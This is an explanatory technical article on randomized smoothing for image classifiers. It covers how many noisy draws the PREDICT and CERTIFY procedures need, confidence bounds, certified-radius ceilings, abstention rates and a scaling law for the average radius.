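# The inference cost of randomised classifiers: how many noisy runs a reliable prediction or robustness certificate needs

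## What is a randomised classifier, and why must it be run many times?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning they always give the same photograph the same label. A randomised classifier adds random noise to the photograph, or to the numbers inside the model, before it computes a label, so two runs on the same photograph can give different labels.

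Randomised classifiers are used because noise reduces a known weakness of neural networks. An attacker who knows a network can usually alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Noise makes such attacks harder, and for one kind of randomised classifier, randomized smoothing, there is a proof that no alteration below a computed size can change the label. An ordinary classifier runs its model once per photograph, while randomized smoothing runs it from a few dozen to a hundred thousand times, depending on what the user wants to know.

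### One photograph, many draws

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of a king penguin that the image network VGG classifies correctly. After they added a perturbation so faint that they had to magnify it tenfold to show it on the page, VGG classified the photograph as a chihuahua.

A randomised classifier adds random noise to the penguin photograph before labelling it. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The program adds a fresh random value to each number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. The distribution's standard deviation, sigma, sets the strength of the noise. At a sigma of 0.5, a coarse grain covers the whole picture. An ordinary network, the base classifier, then processes the noisy copy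 once and returns a single label. One noisy copy passed once through the base classifier is called a draw, and n is the number of draws used for one input.

Suppose 100 draws give 80 votes for penguin, 15 for chihuahua and 5 for other labels. The classifier returns the most common label, penguin.

A classifier that stops after one draw is also randomised, and it needs little computation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, note that a single draw is enough for a user who wants only a classification. For the penguin, though, that classification would be wrong about one time in five. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) calls this kind of procedure a "probabilistic mapping", which maps each input to a distribution over labels. Each draw gives one sample from that distribution, so it takes many draws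 to find out which label is most likely and by how much.

The noise is far larger than the attack. Across all 150,528 entries, noise at a sigma of 0.5 has a typical Euclidean length of about 194 (0.5 times the square root of 150,528). In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) could guarantee a label against attacks of length up to roughly 3. A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. They explain informally that the large random perturbation drowns out the small malicious one. A network trained only on clean photographs will often fail on such noisy copies, so they trained the base classifier on noisy images.

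### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

The guarantee belongs to an idealised object. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under the noise, counted over all possible noise and not just over the 100 copies that somebody happened to try. In symbols, with f for the base classifier, x for the input and ε for the Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

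The smoothed classifier g is deterministic. For a given base classifier and sigma, every photograph has one fixed smoothed label. The top-class probability, p_A, is the true probability that a draw returns that label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. In the penguin example, 0.80 is an estimate of p_A, whose true value remains unknown.

Cohen and his co-authors proved that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every change to the input whose Euclidean length is below

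R = (sigma / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve's area to its left. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, and the value grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the penguin's true probabilities were 0.80 and 0.15, the radius at a sigma of 0.5 would be 0.47.

Most work uses a simpler form. The runner-up can have at most what the leader leaves over, so p_B is never more than 1 − p_A. Putting in that worst case gives

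R = sigma × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The simpler formula reduces the penguin's radius slightly, to 0.42, but doesn't require an estimate of p_B. It loses more when the votes are spread across many classes. With p_A at 0.45 and p_B at 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29, while the simpler one gives none because it needs p_A above one half.

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Radius at sigma 0.25 | Radius at sigma 0.5 | Radius at sigma 1.0 |
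| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

A row of this table does not describe one photograph at three noise levels, since p_A usually drops as sigma rises.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and the attacker's version has a cloud of its own. For nearby inputs the two clouds overlap heavily (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*), so the share of the cloud in which the base classifier answers "penguin" can change only gradually, which limits what an attacker can do to the vote. The share changes fastest if the border between "penguin" and everything else is flat and at right angles to the attacker's push. Such a border is sigma × Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from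 the photograph, and once the attacker has moved that far, the cloud is centred on the border and the vote is split evenly. With any other border, "penguin" keeps its lead for at least that distance. Noise of length 194 yields radii near 1 because the cloud's spread in any single direction is only sigma.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reach the same result another way. They show that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability can change by at most 1/sigma per unit of distance. In the worst case, the leader's value falls and the runner-up's rises at that rate until the two meet at distance R. The formula for R has a factor of one half because both values move.

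The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may be a network of any size or design. It is also tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. The theorem certifies that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If the base classifier mistakes most noisy copies of a penguin photograph for chihuahuas, the theorem certifies the label "chihuahua". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with a sigma of 0.25, and 67% ordinary accuracy. For radius 3, their best choice was a sigma of 1.0, which gave 12% certified accuracy and reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

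### From heuristic to theorem

Noise was first used as a heuristic, without a robustness certificate. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, took a majority vote over random points in a small cube around the image. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, summed scores over about ten runs of a network with noise layers. Also in 2017, Xie and colleagues resized and padded the image at random, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that gets past this defence by optimising over the random transformations. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first certificate at ImageNet scale with their system PixelDP. Differential privacy is a theory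 of how to randomise a computation on a database so that no single record has much influence on the output; they treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Later that year Li and colleagues proved a larger radius with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both radii were smaller than the true one, which the 2019 theorem established. The name randomized smoothing comes from the same 2019 paper.

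### Why nobody computes p_A exactly

p_A is the only term in the formula that is hard to compute. To compute it exactly, you would have to find the region of a 150,528-dimensional space where the network outputs "penguin" and work out how much of the Gaussian's probability lies inside it.

For a classifier with a single flat boundary, the probability p_A is easy to compute. It is Φ(distance to the boundary / sigma), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the radius formula returns exactly that distance. A deep network's boundary has no such description, and Salman and colleagues say only that it is not clear how to compute p_A for a deep network.

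*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that computing exactly how often a network's output has a given property is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof constructs a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input satisfies the formula, so anyone who could compute the share of inputs with output 1 could also count the solutions. That proof applies to networks with two-valued inputs, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for inputs that take any value between 0 and 1. These results are a good reason not to wait for an exact method, although neither is about Gaussian noise around a photograph, and worst-case hardness does not rule out a shortcut for a particular trained network.

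Sampling avoids the geometry. The share of n draws that return "penguin" estimates p_A with a typical error of √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), however many pixels the image has. For a p_A of 0.8, that error is 0.04 after 100 draws and 0.004 after 10,000. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of n, each further decimal place needs a hundred times as many draws, which accounts for much of the computation in randomized smoothing.

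Every answer is a statistical estimate, and an unlucky set of noise draws can make it wrong. The user therefore sets a failure probability, alpha, usually 0.001, as the allowed chance that the sampling procedure returns a wrong label or a false certificate. If the draws don't give enough evidence to meet that limit, the procedure abstains and returns no label or no certificate. For a certificate, it also replaces the raw vote share with a Clopper-Pearson bound, a lower confidence bound on p_A computed from the number of votes out of n.

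Alpha limits the chance that the noise drawn for a given photograph produces a false certificate. Lecuyer and colleagues observe that an attacker can raise this chance only by submitting the same attack many times or by gaining control of the source of randomness. Repeated submission is plausible. At an alpha of 0.001, someone who submits one image a thousand times could get one false certificate on average.

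### Label, radius or scores

How many draws are enough depends on what the user is asking for.

Often only the label is needed, so there must be enough draws to identify the leading class, but the exact size of its lead is irrelevant. With the penguin at 80% and the chihuahua at 15%, this takes few draws. Lecuyer and colleagues found that 25 were enough in practice.

Certifying a radius takes more draws than predicting a label, because the radius is calculated directly from the bound on p_A. As the table above shows, large radii need a p_A very close to 1, and telling 0.99 from 0.999 takes far more draws than telling 80% from 15%. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 50 draws for the label and 1,950 for the certificate, while Cohen and colleagues used 100 to pick the class and 100,000 to bound its probability.

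Other users want the full vector of class scores. A neural network normally outputs a score for every class, with the scores adding up to 1, and its label is the class with the highest score. Voting discards the scores. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a draw in which the network is 51% confident counts as much as one in which it is 99% confident. In their two-class example, 95% of the draws agree but each is barely confident. The certified radius is large, but the label deserves little trust, which matters for a driving system or a diagnosis. They therefore average the score vectors over the draws instead of counting votes. This means estimating the expected score of each class under the noise, which on ImageNet is 1,000 unknown numbers instead of one.

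### What an answer costs

For all of these requests the bill has the same form:

cost = number of draws × cost per draw

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 draws, or 1.1 milliseconds per draw. Predicting a label from 100 draws took 0.15 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per draw. The difference in total time comes almost entirely from the number of draws. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at 110 seconds per image, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

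The time per draw can be shorter when many draws are run together. With PixelDP, a single draw took 0.01 seconds and 1,000 draws took 1.23 seconds, so each draw in the large batch took about an eighth as long, presumably because a graphics card processes many draws at once.

The compute per draw and the number of draws needed are not independent. A smaller base classifier uses less compute per draw, but if it is less accurate under noise, p_A falls, and it may then be unable to certify a radius that the larger model could, however many draws are taken.

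## How many draws does it take to name the right label?

A few dozen draws are enough when the base classifier gives one label most of the time. The number needed rises steeply as the two leading labels approach a tie, and at an exact tie no number is enough. A user who sees only the votes doesn't know how close the two labels are, so the procedure has to use the votes to test whether they are enough to name the right label.

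### The PREDICT procedure

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure PREDICT. The user chooses n and alpha in advance, and PREDICT then does the following:

1. It makes n noisy copies of the photograph, runs the base classifier on each and counts the votes for every label.
2. It takes the two labels with the most votes. Call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. It computes how often a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least as uneven as n_A to n_B in either direction. This is a two-sided binomial test, and the result is its p-value.
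4. If the p-value is at most alpha, it returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains.

In the penguin example, PREDICT ignores the five votes for other labels and tests penguin's 80 votes against chihuahua's 15. A fair coin flipped 95 times would give a split this uneven less than once in a billion tries, so PREDICT returns "penguin".

The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's is at most alpha. PREDICT can also abstain, and this guarantee does not limit how often it does.

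At an alpha of 0.001, PREDICT needs at least eleven draws to return a label. Eleven unanimous votes have a p-value of 2/2,048, just under 0.001, which is the probability that a fair coin gives eleven heads or eleven tails. For ten unanimous votes, the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With 100 draws and only two labels appearing, PREDICT returns a label at a split of 67 to 33 (p = 0.0009) but abstains at 66 to 34 (p = 0.0018).

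| Draws (n) | Votes the leader needs if only two labels appear | Lead in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 11 | 100 |
| 20 | 18 | 80 |
| 50 | 37 | 48 |
| 100 | 67 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 3.3 |

PREDICT often abstains even when the leading label is right. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) describes a radio signal that an attacker had altered so that the receiver misread its type. The classifier labelled 14 of 20 noisy copies with the true type and 6 with the attacker's. The p-value was 0.115, so the classifier abstained even at a lenient alpha of 0.05.

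### Why testing the top two labels is enough

PREDICT chooses which two of ImageNet's 1,000 labels to compare only after seeing the votes. This seems to bias the test in the leader's favour, because a label that leads has probably had some luck. The usual correction would be to divide alpha among the leader's 999 rivals and test each at a significance level of about one in a million.

PREDICT doesn't need this correction, thanks to a result that Hung and Fithian (2016) proved in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. Their example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214 and the other candidates fewer. They test 276 against 214 as if nobody else had been in the race and get a p-value of 0.006. At the 5% level they conclude that Trump really was ahead of the whole field. (PREDICT, at an alpha of 0.001, would have abstained.)

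To see why this is valid, suppose that the wrong label, chihuahua, leads. In the worst case, chihuahua and penguin are equally probable, and the votes for the two split like tosses of a fair coin. Knowing that chihuahua is ahead rules out about half of the possible splits, which doubles the probability of any large lead. A two-sided test already includes that doubling, because it counts large leads in both directions. The harder part of the proof shows that the comparison with the runner-up gives the largest p-value of any comparison between the leader and a rival, so a leader that passes it would pass all the others.

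The error rate is therefore at most alpha even among runs in which a wrong label leads. Over all runs, it is at most alpha times the chance of such a run, and that chance is tiny for a photograph like the one of the penguin.

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, found that the original proof mishandles ties for first place, and gave a corrected test. The flaw probably makes no difference to PREDICT. When two labels tie for first, the p-value is 1 and PREDICT abstains, and it returns a wrong label only if that label is well ahead of every other.

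Ignoring the minor labels also saves draws. Hung and Fithian simulated a poll of 50 people in which one candidate had 30% support and nine others shared the rest. Their test confirmed the leader about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for the best earlier method. That method's threshold is set as if two candidates shared all the votes.

The leading label doesn't need a majority either. If 100 draws give 40 votes for penguin, 10 for chihuahua and 50 scattered over many other labels, PREDICT tests 40 against 10 and returns "penguin" (p = 0.00002). The simpler radius formula, which needs a p_A above one half, would certify nothing here. The same distinction matters when a program samples many answers from a language model and returns the most common one. *CITE* (2026) points out that the top answer can be far ahead of each competitor and still have fewer votes than all of them together,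 and that an earlier certificate for such voting required the stronger, majority-type condition.

### Draws grow with the inverse square of the gap

Write Δ for the gap p_A − p_B. After n draws the leader is ahead by about nΔ votes. The two leading labels together have about n(p_A + p_B) votes, and if they were really tied, the lead would have a standard deviation of √(n(p_A + p_B)). At an alpha of 0.001, PREDICT needs a lead of about 3.29 standard deviations. Setting nΔ equal to 3.29 × √(n(p_A + p_B)) and solving for n gives

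n ≈ 10.8 × (p_A + p_B) / Δ²

With this many draws, PREDICT returns a label about half the time, because the actual lead is as likely to fall below its average as above it. When the gap is narrow, returning a label 19 times out of 20 takes about 2.25 times as many draws.

| p_A | p_B | Gap | Draws for an even chance of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 970 |
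| 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 24,000 |
| 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.002 | 2.4 million |

The factor 10.8 is the square of 3.29 and depends only on alpha. For small alpha it grows roughly as 2 × ln(1/alpha), so the number of draws grows as log(1/alpha) divided by the squared gap. Lowering alpha from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the factor from 10.8 to 23.9, which requires only 2.2 times as many draws. Dividing alpha among 999 rivals would have required about the same increase. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses one smoothed classifier to decide whether a second smoothed classifier or a more accurate unprotected network should label the photograph. It runs each test at alpha/2 to keep the overall error at alpha, which by this rule requires only about 12% more draws per test.

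A cleverer test could not escape the squared gap. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, start from a lower bound that applies to every procedure which always answers in the end and errs with probability at most alpha, including procedures that decide as they go when to stop. Near a tie, the bound on the average number of draws works out at

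2 × (p_A + p_B) / Δ² × ln(1 / (2.4 × alpha))

For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, that is about 1,080 draws. PREDICT with a fixed n needs about 2,200 to answer 19 times out of 20, so it is within a small factor of the best possible when the photograph's difficulty is known. It wastes more draws when n is set for hard photographs but most are easy, which is why stopping early helps.

### Abstentions on ImageNet

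In 2019 Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with a sigma of 0.25 and an alpha of 0.001. The base classifier was ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. They could not know the smoothed classifier's true label, so they used the most common label over 100,000 draws as the reference.

| Draws (n) | Right label | Wrong label, same as the smoothed classifier's | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
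| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

To the nearest percent, PREDICT never returned a label that differed from the reference.

Abstentions fall at about the rate expected from the gap-squared rule. Taking ten times as many draws reduces the lead that PREDICT requires by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If photographs are spread fairly evenly over the small gaps, abstentions should fall by the same factor with each tenfold increase, from 12% to 3.8% and then 1.2%. The match may be partly luck, but if the pattern holds, getting from 1% to 0.1% would take about a million draws per photograph.

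Raising the number of draws, n, from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by eleven percentage points, adding four points of correct labels and seven of wrong ones. Each prediction took 15 seconds, a hundred times as long. Cohen and colleagues conclude that little accuracy is lost with an n as small as 100, and their table supports this. These percentages come from one network from 2019, and a base classifier that is more consistent under noise would abstain less at the same n.

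Results for newer models are similarly mixed. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smoothed two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, that look for attacks in network traffic. Increasing the number of draws from 200 to 1,000 cut abstentions from 9.2% to 4.2% in one case and from 23.1% to 17.5% in another, but left them at 3.0% in a third. Certified accuracy rose by only 1.2 points on average. The abstentions here are failures to certify, which is a harder task than PREDICT's, so their rates can't be compared with the ImageNet ones.

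### Errors that more draws cannot remove

At 10,000 draws, PREDICT returned a wrong label for 30% of the ImageNet photographs because the smoothed classifier itself misclassified them.

Suppose the base classifier labels a penguin photograph "chihuahua" in 60% of draws and "penguin" in 40%. With 100 draws, PREDICT abstains about nine times in ten, because "chihuahua" seldom reaches the required 67 votes. With 1,000 draws, it returns "chihuahua" 99.9% of the time. The extra draws replace a useful abstention with a confident mistake, yet the guarantee still holds because "chihuahua" is the smoothed classifier's label.

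*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves the general version for votes among a language model's sampled answers, and calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier". The chance of a wrong verdict shrinks exponentially with the number of votes if the right answer is the most probable one, but if a wrong answer is the most probable, voting settles on it just as fast. The two cases can't be distinguished from the votes alone, so measuring this error requires labelled test inputs. Reducing it requires a better base classifier or a different sigma.

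### Forced abstention

Near-ties are rare on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can create them. The certified radius guarantees only that the leading label stays in the lead, however small its margin. An attacker who stays inside the radius can lower p_A to just over one half and raise the runner-up's probability to just under it. PREDICT then abstains almost every time, even though the smoothed classifier's label hasn't changed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

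The proof of their theorem shows that, in the worst case, an attack of length d reduces the top-class probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/sigma). The table applies this formula to a penguin image with p_A = 0.80, sigma = 0.5 and a single rival label, which gives a certified radius of 0.42.

| Length of the attack | Worst-case p_A | Draws for an even chance of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 30 |
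| 0.20 | 0.67 | 93 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 300 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 9,800 |
| 0.42 | 0.5006 | more than 6 million |

With n = 100, PREDICT is therefore reliable over less than half of the certified radius. These are worst cases, and an attacker may need a larger perturbation against a real network.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an abstention. If the system hands the photograph to a person or a slower program, an attacker can overload that fallback by causing many abstentions. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied this danger for other certification methods, where the attacker tampers with the training data. Poisoning 1% of the data cut the share of inputs with a certificate by up to 95 percentage points and shifted the work to the fallback. They did not attack PREDICT, but its abstentions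 would burden the fallback in the same way.

Always returning the leading label avoids abstentions but gives up the guarantee, because the answer is close to random when the top labels are nearly tied. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses both policies. It reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, since hiding them would overstate the guarantee. When it tests attacks, it always returns a label, so that an attack can't fail merely because the model abstained.

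Randomness in the returned label can even hinder an attacker. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, tested three attacks on a smoothed ResNet-50 that always returns a label. The attacks used only those labels, and they needed larger changes to the photograph when the classifier used fewer draws, because random answers near the boundary disrupted their search for it. The result covers only these three attacks, and an attacker could presumably undo much of the effect by repeating each query and taking the majority label.

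The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to certify a smaller radius, within which the leading label keeps a set margin over the runner-up. They leave the proof to others, but for two labels it follows from the worst-case formula above. To preserve a margin m, the radius becomes

R = sigma × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹((1 + m) / 2))

The second term is subtracted from the radius and is the same for every photograph. At n = 100, PREDICT needs a margin of about 0.34, which at a sigma of 0.5 reduces every radius by 0.22. The penguin's radius falls from 0.42 to 0.20, and a photograph with a p_A below 0.67 has no such radius. The reduction is 0.07 at n = 1,000 and 0.02 at n = 10,000, so keeping more of the radius takes more draws. An attack at the edge of the reduced radius still leaves PREDICT only an even chance of answering, and a more dependable answer needs a larger margin. Kumar and colleagues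 later proved a related bound for averaged class scores, which limits how far an attack of a given length can shrink the margin between two classes.

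## How many draws does it take to certify a radius, and what fraction of inputs is lost with fewer?

About 1,000 draws certify most of the radius that a typical photograph can have, and 10,000 certify nearly all of it. The customary 100,000 draws help mainly with radii above 3 sigma. Predicting a label usually takes far fewer draws, because it doesn't require a bound on p_A.

### The CERTIFY procedure

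Cohen and colleagues call their certification procedure CERTIFY. With their usual settings it does the following:

1. It makes 100 draws and picks the label with the most votes.
2. It sets those votes aside, makes 100,000 fresh draws and counts the votes for the picked label.
3. It computes a lower bound on that label's probability, which is too high with a probability of at most alpha.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the label and the radius sigma × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

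The first batch can be small because the base classifier usually gives most of its votes to one label. If the first 100 draws yield the wrong label, that label normally gets less than half of the votes in the second batch, and CERTIFY abstains. A bad guess wastes 100,000 draws but does not raise the chance of a false certificate above alpha.

The second batch has to be fresh because reused votes would be biased towards the label they were used to pick. Suppose that penguin and chihuahua are exactly tied, so that any certificate is false, and the program makes ten draws. Ten unanimous votes put the bound at 0.501, just enough for a certificate. If the program settled on "penguin" beforehand, the chance of ten penguin votes is 1 in 1,024, which is within an alpha of 0.001. If it instead picks whichever label leads in those ten draws, ten chihuahua votes also produce a certificate, and the chance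 of a false one doubles. Unlike PREDICT's two-sided test, CERTIFY's one-sided bound does not account for this doubling.

Doubling is the worst case, and reusing votes makes almost no difference away from a tie. But a separate batch of 100 draws adds only 0.1% to the computation, so there is little reason to skip it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (short fingerprints that identify altered copies of known images), still draws the two batches independently.

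### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose that 90 of 100 fresh draws return "penguin". The true p_A could be 0.90, or it could be lower and the draws were lucky. If p_A were 0.70, 90 or more penguin votes would occur less than twice in a million tries, so 0.70 is implausible. The Clopper-Pearson method raises the candidate value until the chance of getting at least that many votes reaches alpha. For 90 votes out of 100 and an alpha of 0.001, the lower bound is 0.775.

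In symbols, for k votes out of n, the bound is the value p that solves

P(at least k votes in n draws, if the true probability is p) = alpha

Software computes the bound as the alpha quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. If the label gets no votes, the bound is 0.

A simpler textbook bound subtracts 3.09 standard errors from the vote share. For 90 votes out of 100, it gives 0.807, which is too high for the stated alpha. When all votes agree, the standard error is zero and the bound is 1, which would mean an infinite radius from any number of draws. The Clopper-Pearson bound avoids both errors because it uses the exact binomial probabilities.

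### The ceiling on the radius

The best result CERTIFY can get is a unanimous vote. If the true probability is p, then n draws all return the label with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to alpha gives a bound of alpha^(1/n), and the largest radius that n draws can certify is

R_max = sigma × Φ⁻¹(alpha^(1/n))

For large n, the bound is about 1 − ln(1/alpha)/n. At an alpha of 0.001, n draws that all return the same label show only that the probability of noise producing a different label is below about 6.9/n. This caps the certified radius even for a base classifier that returns the same label everywhere, whose true radius is infinite.

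The table sets this best case beside a photograph on which 90% of the votes agree, with alpha at 0.001.

| Draws (n) | Bound on p_A, all votes agree | Radius, all votes agree | Radius, 90% of votes agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50 sigma | 0.76 sigma |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 sigma | 1.11 sigma |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 sigma | 1.23 sigma |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 sigma | 1.26 sigma |
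| Unlimited | 1 | no limit | 1.28 sigma |

The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of draws because the tails of the bell curve are thin. Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4 sigma needs about 100,000 draws, but their own formula gives about 220,000. A radius of 5 sigma needs 24 million.

With 90% agreement, extra draws soon add little to the radius. It cannot exceed 1.28 sigma, and 1,000 draws already certify 1.11 sigma. Going from 10,000 draws to 100,000 adds less than 0.04 sigma, and those 90,000 draws take about 99 seconds on the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used. A much larger radius for this photograph would require a base classifier that is more consistent under noise, or a larger sigma that doesn't make the classifier less consistent.

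The ceiling is plainly visible in published results. At a sigma of 0.5 and 100,000 draws it is 1.91. Cohen and colleagues report 29% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 for this sigma, and zero at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a sigma of 0.25 gives 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.0, where the ceiling is 0.95. The zeros do not mean that the smoothed classifier is fragile at those distances. With about 220,000 draws, every ImageNet photograph whose votes all agreed would have a certificate at radius 2.0. (The paper's summary table credits its 19% at radius 2.0 to a sigma of 0.5, which the ceiling rules out. The detailed table credits it to a sigma of 1.0.)

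### Which inputs lose their certificate

With unlimited draws, a correctly labelled photograph counts towards certified accuracy at radius r if its p_A is above Φ(r/sigma). With n draws, the lower bound on p_A must exceed that threshold, so the vote share must be somewhat higher. This excludes photographs whose p_A is only just above Φ(r/sigma).

For a radius of 1.0 at a sigma of 0.5, the threshold is Φ(2), or 0.977, which even a unanimous vote cannot reach with fewer than 301 draws. The next table shows the vote share that CERTIFY needs and an estimate of the resulting certified accuracy. The bottom row is what Cohen and colleagues measured with 100,000 draws, and the other rows are interpolated between the radii in their tables.

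| Draws (n) | Vote share needed | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | out of reach | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | about 17% | about 34% |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | about 21% | about 36% |
| 100,000 | 97.9% | 22% | 37% |

Reducing the draws from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers the share of inputs certified by about one percentage point. Reducing them to 1,000 lowers it by about three points on ImageNet and five on CIFAR-10, where more photographs have a p_A near the threshold. With 100 draws, the radius is larger than the maximum that can be certified, so no inputs are certified.

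Cohen and colleagues also projected a similar curve for several values of n. They took the votes from 100,000 draws and applied the Clopper-Pearson formula with smaller and larger n, assuming the vote shares would stay the same. This is reasonable for an average over many photographs, but it ignores the random variation in vote shares from an actual small sample.

### A scaling law for the average radius

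The workshop paper *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?* reported in 2023 that cutting the draws a hundredfold reduced the average certified radius less than one might expect. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, turned this observation into a formula:

average radius with n draws / average radius with unlimited draws ≈ 1 − 1.64 × z/√n

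Here z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. A follow-up paper defines z as Φ⁻¹(1 − alpha/2), which is 3.29 at an alpha of 0.001. A one-sided bound would use 3.09, so in this respect the formula slightly overstates the loss of radius. By the formula, 100 draws certify 46% of the ideal average radius, 1,000 certify 83%, 10,000 certify 95% and 100,000 certify 98%.

The derivation has three steps. First, the average Clopper-Pearson bound is approximately the textbook one, p_A − z × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). Second, this bound goes into the radius formula, with Φ⁻¹(p) replaced by an algebraic approximation, (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135) / 0.1975. Dividing by the ideal radius cancels sigma and leaves

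1 − 0.135 × h(p_A) × z/√n

where

h(p) = (p^(−0.365) × (1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5 × (1 − p)^(−0.365)) / (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)

Third, they treat h as constant, at about 12.14, for every p_A above 0.8. Multiplying this by 0.135 gives 1.64. The fraction lost is then the same for every photograph, so it is also the average fraction lost.

The first version assumed that p_A is spread evenly from some value of at least 0.8 up to 1. For an even spread from 0.5 to 1, the coefficient became 2. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, dropped the assumption of an even spread and required only that nearly all inputs have a p_A above 0.7. Their histograms for image classifiers do show that most inputs have a p_A close to 1.

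The weak step is treating 0.135 × h as a constant 1.64. Its value is 2.5 at a p_A of 0.7, 1.7 at 0.8, 1.3 at 0.95, 1.6 at 0.99 and 2.8 at 0.999, so 1.64 is a fair average over the middle of the range but too low at both ends. The error matters more at the upper end, where photographs have the largest radii, than at the lower end, where the radii are small and add little to the average.

Seferis and colleagues tested the law on the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had released, including four for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average radius as a share of its value at 10,000 draws.

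| Draws (n) | Predicted by the law | Measured on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | below zero | 22–24% |
| 50 | 25% | 38–41% |
| 100 | 49% | 51–55% |
| 250 | 70% | 65–72% |
| 500 | 80% | 73–80% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 81–87% |

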